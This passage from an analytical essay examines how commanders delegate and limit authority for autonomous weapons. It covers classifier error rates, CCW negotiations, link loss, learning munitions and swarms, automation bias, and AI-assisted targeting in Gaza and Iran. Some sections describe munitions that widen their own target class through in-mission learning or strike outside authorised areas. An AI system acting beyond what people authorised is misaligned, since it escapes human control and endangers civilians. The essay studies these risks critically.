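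An object that matches the target class may not be a military objective, and the commander can estimate that risk. Suppose the enemy crews have switched their radars off, and the munitions use cameras to search for the vehicles that carry the radars. The box holds 10 radars and 500 civilian objects that look similar, mostly lorries. The classifier, the software that sorts objects in the camera images, detects 95% of the radars and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects. A smaller box holds 8 radars and 50 similar civilian objects. All these figures are illustrative.

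| | Large box | Small box |
|---|---|---|
| Radars | 10 | 8 |
| Similar civilian objects | 500 | 50 |
| Correct detections | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Wrong detections | 5 | 0.5 |
| Share of detections that are wrong | 34% | 6% |

About a third of the strikes in the large box are wrong, even though the software leaves 99% of civilian objects alone, because those objects outnumber the radars by fifty to one. An officer who hears the 99% figure might expect only about 1% of the strikes to be wrong. If a box holds *R* radars and *C* similar civilian objects, and the software detects a share *d* of the radars and wrongly flags a share *f* of the civilian objects, the wrong share of all detections is *fC* / (*dR* + *fC*). Engineers can improve *d* and *f*, but the commander determines *R* and *C* when he draws the box.

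If the six munitions each strike one of the detected objects at random, the commander should expect about two wrong strikes in the large box and about 0.4 in the small one, or roughly four in every ten missions. The drawback is that the small box leaves out two radars. To get the same 6% in the large box by improving the software alone, engineers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags eightfold, from 1% to 0.125%. The risk the commander accepts therefore depends on the scope of the grant as well as the quality of the sensor.

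Lengthening the mission has the same effect as enlarging the area. If 100 new lorries an hour drive through the small box, the classifier scans about 83 civilian objects in a 20-minute mission, and about 10% of its detections will be wrong. In a two-hour mission it scans 250, and the share of wrong detections rises to about 25%.

The commander can also require a closer match before the weapon strikes. If a stricter threshold cut the detection rate to 80% and the rate of wrong flags to 0.2%, the large box would yield 8 correct detections and 1 wrong one, so 11% would be wrong. The weapon would miss about two radars on average, instead of half a radar. Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on what the radars threaten and what the similar objects are, since hitting a bus full of people is worse than hitting a parked lorry.

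A limit on the number of engagements can also serve as a checkpoint, but only if someone can see what the munitions hit. During the CCW expert group's final session in 2026, a revised draft from the chair left out the explicit reference to this limit, and Norway asked him to restore it. Norway's delegate called a limit on engagements "before some kind of reauthorization is required" a very practical way to keep results in line with what the command intended, according to the United Nations transcript. Norway's argument holds in the large box, where the chance that at least one of the first two strikes is wrong is about 57%. An officer who examined both results would more likely than not discover the problem with four munitions still unused.

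### Where the one per cent comes from

The commander's estimate depends on test results, and rare errors take many tests to rule out. Software that wrongly flags 1% of civilian objects has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 trials, so roughly 300 clean trials are needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The same confidence that the rate is below 0.125% requires about 2,400 clean trials. Shrinking the box requires no more trials of the classifier, but the staff must count the lorries correctly.

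Test results also apply only to conditions like those of the test. In the earlier example of the hidden defect, the manufacturer's classifier failed in three of 40 trials in heavy rain, or 7.5%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. If rain raised the camera munition's rate of wrong flags to 7.5% and left detection unchanged, the same order with the large box would produce 37.5 wrong detections and 9.5 correct ones, so about four in five would be wrong.

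Enemies create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. The ICRC argues in the 2026 version of its position paper that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, because of hacking, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons. For example, a radar crew that has lost two vehicles to camera-guided munitions will soon hang netting over the third, or put a frame on a farm lorry to make it look like a radar. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary who favours these weapons, concedes in his CNAS paper that AI is brittle in unexpected circumstances and that commanders must not expect too much of it.

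The ICRC's position paper also distinguishes several ways a weapon can go wrong. The target profile may fit civilian objects, the sensor may misread the scene, the software may trigger a strike wrongly, or the warhead may miss. A laboratory test of the software would leave the other three unexamined. In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC urged states to keep a provision for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and a requirement that the functions that identify, select and engage targets be adequately predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This is a loss for commanders, because testing gives them little protection if nobody has to define an acceptable result.

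A commander can limit authorisation to the conditions in which the weapon was tested. If nobody has tested the munition in heavy rain, heavy rain becomes a reason to abort. The commander should prefer abort triggers that can be measured independently of the classifier, such as weather and light, over the classifier's own score, because a classifier can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data.

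### Which orders the weapon should accept

A person who receives a strange order over the radio can ask the caller to repeat it or ring headquarters, but a munition needs some way to check that an order is genuine. Engineers call this check authentication. The armed force has to be confident that the message came from its own side, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it is not a recording of an earlier order.

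Authenticating an order confirms who sent it, but not that the sender had the authority to give it. If a captain who may only narrow the box in which the weapon may operate sends an order to widen it, the order is invalid even though it is genuine. The weapon's settings therefore have to specify who may make each kind of change, just as a written delegation names the post that receives it.

An armed force should check orders that widen its munitions' authority more strictly than orders to stop, because someone who forged an order adding a new target class could direct the munitions at a town. It might reasonably require two officers to agree before the munitions search a wider area.

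States have argued over whether the machine may change its own settings. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have had states ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission. That wording would allow a long series of small changes, each insignificant by itself. In September 2026 the chair told the expert group, according to the United Nations transcript, that he was using "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is a little better, but someone other than the machine still has to judge what is material.

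Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep the assurance that only a human can change these parameters. Israel objected, and its delegate argued in the United Nations transcript that lawful updates may occur within limits fixed in advance, without anyone's involvement at the time. He or she proposed forbidding only modifications that would violate international humanitarian law. According to the transcript, Turkey accepted the final report on the understanding that a system may still perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters a person has already authorised.

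Turkey's reading is sensible, because a munition that flies round a storm has not changed the authority it was given. Israel's wording would allow much more. If a munition followed a radar lorry 3 km outside its authorised area and destroyed it, the strike might well comply with IHL even though nobody had authorised it. If the lorry had driven into a border strip that the government had put off limits to avoid a wider war, the strike could risk starting that war even if it complied with IHL.

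### Taking permission back

A message that withdraws a munition's permission to fire, like one that revokes a subordinate's authority, takes effect only when it arrives. The commander can guard against a failed link by making the permission expire after a set time, such as ten minutes, unless a new signal renews it. If the link fails, the permission expires and the attack ends without any message.

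Under the December 2025 draft, states were to ensure that autonomous weapons could be deactivated in time "and/or" contained a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. In the CCW's protocol on mines, a self-destructing munition blows itself up, self-neutralisation makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation happens when an essential part such as a battery runs out. All three eventually end the danger, but none lets a commander who sees refugees on the road stop the weapon immediately. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody could recall would have met the draft's terms if its battery ran out on schedule.

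One of the sharper disputes of the 2026 session was over how much ability to intervene the law requires. Ireland had proposed that people retain the capacity to put their judgement into effect throughout the operation. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate replied that this implied constant human control and was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway read the proposal differently, as meaning that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that point. Pakistan distinguished care from capacity, since a commander may act with perfect diligence at launch and still have no means of restraining what the weapon does next.

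Work's CNAS paper gives a good example in support of Singapore's position. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles, and each one finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself within seconds. Work calculates that requiring human supervision of every warhead would take 40 operators, and warns that such a rule could push commanders back to unguided weapons that kill more civilians. For this bomb, the last practical moment to withdraw permission is therefore before release. But the warheads cover an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, or seven hectares, and civilians hardly have time to drive into it. The munitions in the radar mission search an area more than 1,400 times as large for two hours, so Work's example does little to excuse a commander who sends them out with no way to call them back.

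### When the link fails

The commander has to decide before launch whether the munitions will stop, return or continue if they lose contact, because new instructions cannot reach them after that.

If the weapons abandon their attack when they lose contact with the commander, they won't carry out a strike he might have wanted to prevent. They still have to come down somewhere, preferably away from houses. The enemy also gains a cheap defence, because a jammer beside each radar would end every attack.

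Returning saves expensive munitions if they have enough fuel and somebody can make them safe on arrival. A crew on the ground may have trouble telling a returning munition from an enemy one, particularly if it cannot answer a radio challenge, and the enemy may be able to follow it back.

Letting munitions continue after they lose contact preserves the attack and makes jamming less attractive to the enemy. But nobody can then act on new information, so the attack depends on the last judgement a person made. A commander can reasonably let them continue only if, on the information he had when contact failed, he would have been entitled to launch them without any link for the time they have left. He may well pass that test for an hour over open sea with no shipping nearby, but might fail it within minutes beside a road that refugees use. He can set different rules for different parts of the same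 area, so that the munitions stop near the road and continue in the hills.

A munition may be unable to distinguish enemy jamming from a brief loss of signal, such as when it flies behind a ridge. A short grace period gives it time to regain contact in the second case. The commander should base the length of that period on how quickly civilians could arrive, not on the average length of a radio fault.

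A more reliable link does not fully solve the problem either. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the Pentagon never fielded, had trouble with a rule in the US directive on autonomy that a weapon unable to finish in the intended time should stop or request operator input. CNAS notes that a data link could have solved this, but would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities. An enemy could send a forged stop order over the same link that carries the commander's orders. Ship-defence systems largely avoid this problem because their crews are on board.

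### Weapons that learn or replan in the field

A munition that replans chooses a new route or searches in a different order when something blocks its way. It needs no new authorisation as long as the new plan stays within its settings, just as a pilot needs no new orders to fly round a thunderstorm.

Learning is more troublesome because it can change what a setting means. Suppose the remaining camera munitions adjust their software after each strike, and the first two radars destroyed were on lorries with green covers. The software gives green covers more weight and begins to flag farm lorries that have them. No officer has changed the target class, which is still "air-defence radars", but the munitions now attack a broader range of objects.

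An officer who widened his own target list in this way would be exceeding his authority, even if he sincerely thought the new targets were radars. With the munitions, no person exceeded their authority, because the change took place between the last human decision and the strike, and no one with authority adopted it.

The ICRC's position paper would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It calls using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing", and says the concern is greater when machine learning can change how a weapon functions after an attack has begun. The December 2025 draft instead asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Lawyers cannot review a modification that occurs a minute before the strike it leads to. To allow for review, an armed force can have its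 munitions record what they encounter and have engineers use the records afterwards, so that any new version is tested before the next mission. It could also permit learning during a mission within a range it has already tested, but it would then have to show that every version within that range is acceptable, which is much harder than testing one.

### Swarms and sub-delegation between machines

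A swarm is a group of munitions that coordinate during the mission. According to Work, munitions that share target information should confuse enemy defences and make up for losses, so planners can send fewer. To do this, they pass tasks to each other, and the commander may not know which munition carried out which task.

Sari points out on EJIL: Talk! that in a network of sensors and weapons, the components that find a possible target, validate it and strike it may all change with the circumstances. Suppose the commander approved the mission on the evidence that each munition checks a target with its own camera. One munition finds a lorry, cannot reach it and sends the lorry's position to another. The second munition relies on the first one's check and attacks without making its own, from an angle that nobody tested.

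If people handed over tasks this way, it would be sub-delegation, which is valid only if the original grant permits it. If a munition cannot hold authority, it cannot strictly pass any on, but the rule is still a useful test for the commander, who should know which functions the munitions may hand over and have approved that arrangement before launch. The limits should also still apply after a handover. If one munition may search the whole box and another only its northern half, the second must not be allowed to attack a target in the southern half, even if the first has reported it.

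The rule for sharing detections can matter more than the quality of the camera. Suppose all six munitions examine every object in the large box, and their mistakes are independent. If one detection is enough to make an object a target for the whole group, the six will flag about 29 civilian objects along with all 10 radars, and three-quarters of the targets will be wrong. If two particular munitions must both flag an object, they will agree on about nine radars and, on average, 0.05 civilian objects, so fewer than 1% of the targets will be wrong.

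The munitions' errors are unlikely to be independent, since munitions that run the same software will often misread the same lorry in the same rain. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two soldiers. But the comparison shows that the grant of authority should specify "any" or "both", and that a commander who leaves this choice to the manufacturer may not know what risk he has accepted.

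Complex swarms may also show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that arise from interaction within the group and that nobody specified for any single member. The ICRC says in its position paper that users could then predict the swarm's performance only as a range of probabilities, and it doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects well enough. It concludes that machine-learning swarms of this kind would probably be indiscriminate by nature. This goes too far if the only unpredictable part is which munition strikes which radar. Gunners also work with probabilities, and a commander can accept uncertainty inside a defined area if he has good evidence that nothing outside it is at risk. The ICRC's argument is stronger when the interaction can affect what the swarm treats as a target, because geographic limits cannot prevent that error.

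Even a simple limit on the number of strikes can fail in a swarm. A commander might launch six munitions but permit only four strikes, keeping two in reserve. While the munitions are in contact, they can keep a common count. If jamming separates them after the third strike, each of the remaining three could make what it counts as the fourth. The commander can prevent this by deciding before launch which four may strike, but then loses a strike whenever the enemy shoots one of those four down.

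## When human approval is only a formality

In the radar mission, the munitions pause after two strikes until an officer approves the rest. The pause protects people only if the officer looks at what the first two munitions hit. If he presses "continue" the moment the request appears, he has validly used the release authority his superior granted him, but he has decided almost nothing, because he hasn't considered whether the remaining strikes should go ahead.

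### What a real decision requires

The officer needs information, time, competence and the freedom to say no. He needs pictures of the two wrecks, preferably from something other than the munitions' own cameras, because a message reading "radar destroyed" only repeats the classifier's result. He needs time to study them before the remaining munitions run short of fuel. He must be able to tell a burnt-out radar vehicle from a burnt-out milk lorry, and know that the classifier performs badly in rain. The freedom to say no is the easiest to overlook. If his commander demands an explanation whenever munitions come back unused, but never when they strike, the officer will soon learn to press "continue".

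The Cove describes a commander who receives a target recommendation, with a confidence score of 0.94, from a model supplied by an allied force. He has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and his legal officer has thirty seconds to advise him. Allied analysts he has never met have spent sixteen hours building the intelligence. He asks each side one question by radio and approves the strike, which goes well. The article calls him lucky because no procedure had told him what to ask.

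A commander's approval is a real decision only if he has some chance of noticing a bad recommendation and stopping the attack because of it. He doesn't have to redo sixteen hours of staff work, since commanders always rely on their staff. But if he would have approved the recommendation whether it was good or bad, his approval is a formality, though he may still be liable for the result.

### In, on and out of the loop

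People who write about military AI often describe a person as in, on or out of the loop. The loop is the process that leads from detecting an object to striking it, though *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites legal scholars who use the term for any algorithmic decision-making process. A person *in the loop* must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. A person *on the loop* watches a weapon that will fire unless they stop it. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody can step in once the weapon is active.

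If an operator in the loop does nothing, the attack does not happen, whereas if an operator on the loop does nothing, it goes ahead. But these terms describe only a person's place in the process, not whether they exercise judgement. A captain on the loop makes a decision when he notices a friendly helicopter and switches off automatic fire, while a crew member in the loop may approve every engagement within two seconds without making a real decision. DiNapoli also quotes IBM's assurance that keeping a human in the loop helps to make "an actual person" accountable. That may be so, since the log will contain the name of whoever approved the attack, but that person may not have thought about whether to approve it.

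A state could escape a rule that applies only to autonomous weapons by requiring an operator to approve each target, even if he approves everything. The munition would not be operating autonomously, because it would wait for his approval, but it would hit the same targets as it would without him.

### Automation bias and the Patriot

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) contrasts it with algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice despite evidence that they should follow it.

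During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, but they had little reason to doubt the display. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the accident, they had about a minute to decide, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

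In the second case, it is unclear whether anybody decided to fire. According to Paul Scharre, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as it could. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, set off by an error in an automated aid and made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings.

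A 2005 Defense Science Board report found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach that would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill allied airmen eventually. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

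### The Vincennes

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after men in the control room told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing inside a civil air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code. More distrust of machines would therefore not have saved the passengers.

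The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack. The investigators thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. The captain made a real choice in the sense that he weighed what he heard and could have refused to fire. But he lacked accurate information, although it was on his ship's displays, and the 290 people who died would probably have lived if the crew had trusted their system more.

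### An experiment with 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people defer to advice about military targets. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each person judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which the aircraft was partly or wholly obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

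In most rounds, the respondents then received a recommendation and could change their answer to follow it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this understates how often they yielded when the adviser disagreed with them. If right and wrong advice were equally common, as the design implies, the adviser contradicted the first answer about half the time, however skilled the respondent was. Assuming that few people changed an answer the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answers in roughly 46% of disagreements.

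After advice from an algorithm, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch, with a predicted chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, while those who had got none right switched over 25% of the time. It is worrying for armed forces that people switched almost as often when told the algorithm was still being tested as when told it had been tested extensively. The difference was less than two percentage points.

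Switching answers after seeing an algorithm's advice shows reliance on it, but reliance is bias only when it is unwarranted. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the algorithm well. The respondents were also members of the public, and their answers put nobody's life at risk. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the public on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they see no reason why those personnel would do the task differently. That is doubtful, because they also found that people who are better at the task rely less on advice.

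A smaller study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, published in 2024, used a task closer to a decision to kill. People in a drone simulation judged whether to strike or spare a target, then heard a robot's opinion, which was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgement more than half the time. In both experiments, people made a judgement before they heard the advice. An officer who sees the machine's recommendation first has no earlier judgement to defend, so he may defer even more.

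### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people and that a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time. They said that officers spent around 20 seconds on a target before approving it, often checking only that the target was a man.

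Such a check catches the mistake when Lavender has marked a woman, but not when it has marked a male teacher whose phone records resemble a fighter's. If the reported figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people, and the check would have missed most of those errors.

The Israeli military disputes the account. According to The Cove, the military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its systems aid human analysis rather than replace it, and rejected the figures as "baseless in fact". It has also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

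Both accounts could be partly true. A directive can require independent examination while officers under pressure skip it, particularly when superiors have also raised the number of civilians they may endanger. Records of how long officers spent on each target, and how often they rejected one, would do much to settle the matter, but the military has not published them. The Cove argues that the episode raises the same problem whether the officers took 20 seconds or 200, because any army needs a defined procedure for approving AI recommendations in bulk. That is true, but the time spent still matters, because 200 seconds would at least have allowed an officer to open the file.

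### A thousand targets in a day

American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists target management, object detection in images and generative AI among its functions. Maven recommends targets and people order the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The concern is that people may approve its recommendations so fast that their approval is only a formality.

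US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 2,000 within the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The total reached 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). General Michael Kurilla, former head of Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, told ABC17 News that the command had built a system to handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours. His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, insists, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

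A thousand targets a day is an average of one strike every 86 seconds. That interval does not directly measure how long anyone spent on each target, because staff can prepare targets months before a war and many teams can work at once. Staffing is more informative. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. If 20 people working eight-hour shifts handled 1,000 targets a day, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time, including every check. With 2,000 people, each would get 16 hours of work. Central Command has not said how many people reviewed the Iranian targets.

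Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that the targets are legitimate. Critics made the same complaint at a hearing in Washington in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Neither report gives review times, so the evidence of haste is mostly testimony. More detail is available about the school strike on the first day of the war.

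### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the Associated Press identified 123 of the dead as children. Other counts differ slightly.

The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had long been a school by the time of the strike, but American intelligence maps did not show the change, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. One reason nobody had corrected the maps, according to The New York Times (2026), is that the base belonged to the Guard's navy, while the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically concentrated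 on Iran's missiles.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. An American official told Michigan Public (2026) in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first report in April and Central Command has held it since. O'Connor found it still unpublished on 26 November.

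The part AI played remains in dispute. In March officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. In September, however, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who listed over-reliance on AI, old satellite images and staff cuts among the causes (summarised in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*).

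Petraeus is probably right, but the approval may still have been only a formality. Semafor reports that public sources showed a school on the site, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who saw only the old record would have had little reason to doubt the target. An officer with enough time and perhaps competence could have studied that record for an hour and still approved the strike, because he lacked the information he needed.

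Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off, and what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026).

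If CNN's sources are right, automation bias explains only part of the failure, because people overrode a useful warning from the software. An officer who follows Maven's target recommendations but ignores an alert because checking would take too long is biased towards striking. The Australian analyst Peter Layton, whose work The Cove discusses, calls this action bias and thinks targeting software encourages it, partly by favouring easy targets over hard ones.

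### The revised American doctrine

While the Minab inquiry was under way, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. It approved the new version in April 2026 and did not announce it. Bloomberg reported on 25 June, from internal documents, that the text gives AI a larger potential role in choosing targets, as Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relates. It describes a possible move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in the words quoted by SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*

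The document stresses that humans initiate action under current rules, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg. The document says that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI might require people to monitor strikes instead of starting them. SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog, goes too far in concluding that the doctrine has already moved people into that role. A Joint Staff spokesman said that the changes followed years of study.

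The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) is the only official source, and it is narrower in scope. It reports that the service's targeting manual, reissued on 1 May, adopted 50 revised definitions from joint doctrine and added requirements on reducing civilian harm. Its summary of the manual does not mention AI in targeting.

If American forces ever adopt human monitoring, moving people from in the loop to on the loop, a strike will go ahead when an overworked officer doesn't respond, whereas now it would not. In the Minab case, an alert that nobody had time to read would have had the same result under either arrangement. The change would do the most harm where officers currently hold back targets they haven't yet checked.

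### Whether automation can make review better

People without AI have made the same kind of mistake as the one in Minab. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Analysts trying to locate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency had picked the wrong building. The databases meant to catch such errors did not show the embassy's new address. More human review would not have helped if the reviewers had consulted the same databases.

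Software could have helped in both cases. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. A program can repeat that check for every target every night, which no staff would do by hand. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab and begun using more AI to verify intelligence.

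Defenders of the present system add that human review is already thorough. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. That is the intended procedure, and the officers who approved the Minab strike presumably followed it too.

Automation could also free time for difficult cases. If software reliably cleared 900 of 1,000 targets as isolated military sites, the 20 people in the earlier example could spend 96 minutes on each of the remaining 100, instead of under ten minutes on each of the 1,000. This is the best argument for such systems, but it assumes that commanders use the saved time for review. They can also use it to process more targets. Language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI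 to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). If the same 20 people reviewed 5,000 targets, they would have less than two minutes for each target. Feldstein says that armed forces use these systems primarily to generate as many targets as possible.

The record so far does not show that AI has reduced civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. Image recognition has improved since, so those figures are a poor guide to what Maven can do now, but they show that the Pentagon used the system in operations while its own analysts were still much better at the task.

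### How to tell whether approval is real

An armed force could measure its officers' work to find out whether they are actually making the decisions. The simplest measure is hours of qualified review per target. If 1,000 targets a day each need half an hour from an analyst and half an hour from a lawyer, the headquarters needs at least 125 people working eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with 20 people cannot be doing that review, even if its procedures require it.

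A minimum review time would prevent the 20-second approval, but an officer could let the time pass without looking at anything. Requiring him also to open a recent image and record its date would work better, and might have exposed the error at Minab. For a ship under missile attack, a minimum time would be absurd, so the captain's choice of rules beforehand has to count as the human decision.

Refusal rates are informative when someone also knows how often the recommendations are wrong. If a share *e* of recommendations is wrong and officers refuse a share *r*, they catch at most *r*/*e* of the errors. With 10% wrong and 1% refused, at least nine errors in ten get through. A low refusal rate is harmless if the recommendations are nearly perfect. Officers could also refuse often but at random, so a high rate is little evidence that they recognise errors. Trainers could test this by planting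 false targets among the real ones, with a safeguard to prevent any actual strike, and counting how many the officers catch. Airports similarly test luggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the scans.

Officers could also record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation, so that disagreements become visible. The Cove proposes that a legal officer ask whether the evidence would identify a lawful target without the AI, and what the commander would ask if he had ten more seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* stresses that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They also need to know that questioning one won't damage their careers, so a headquarters should track what happens to the doubts analysts raise and to the analysts themselves.

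These figures are of little use unless someone checks the results of strikes, because a headquarters cannot otherwise know *e*. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Congress created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental strikes on civilians, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sharply cut it back before the war, according to Michigan Public.

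The same test works for the pause in the radar mission. With the camera-guided munitions in the large box, at least one of the first two strikes is wrong in about 57 missions out of 100. If officers let the remaining four munitions continue in 95 of the 100, they went ahead after a wrong strike at least 52 times. They might have had a good reason in a few cases, such as when the wrong strike hit an empty lorry far from any road, but if they cannot give one for the rest, they were not looking at the pictures.

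## Who must approve autonomous weapons under national rules

Before a commander can use an autonomous weapon, officials must have approved that type of weapon for the armed force, perhaps years earlier. They review its design, its test results and how the force intends to use it before allowing engineers to develop it or units to receive it. Authorising its use is a separate decision about one operation, which a commander makes under the rules of engagement and with the release authority a superior has given them.

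A mission needs both approval of the weapon and authority to launch it. Even if officials have approved the radar munition for open country, a commander still needs authority for a specific launch there, and their approval does not allow him to use it in a city. A general with full release authority may not launch the munition if officials never approved it. Politicians sometimes confuse the two approvals. A minister who promises that humans approve every autonomous weapon may mean only that a committee approved the design.

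### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The protocol does not specify who should carry out this review, no outside body checks it, and the state need not publish the result. Only a minority of states are known to review new weapons systematically.

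Lawyers can review most weapons by asking whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. For a rifle, the answers do not depend on the country where it is used. The radar munition does part of the targeting, so whether its use is lawful depends on where it searches, what else is transmitting there and how long it stays. A verdict of "lawful" without conditions would be little help to a commander. A useful review might conclude that he may use the munition against air-defence radars where his staff have ruled out civilian radars of the same type, in weather like that of the tests.

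As a non-party, the United States is not bound by Article 36, but American rules also require a legal review of autonomous weapons.

### What the American directive requires

The United States has published some of the most detailed rules of any state. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. According to the magazine Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to help officials apply it, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

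The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate".

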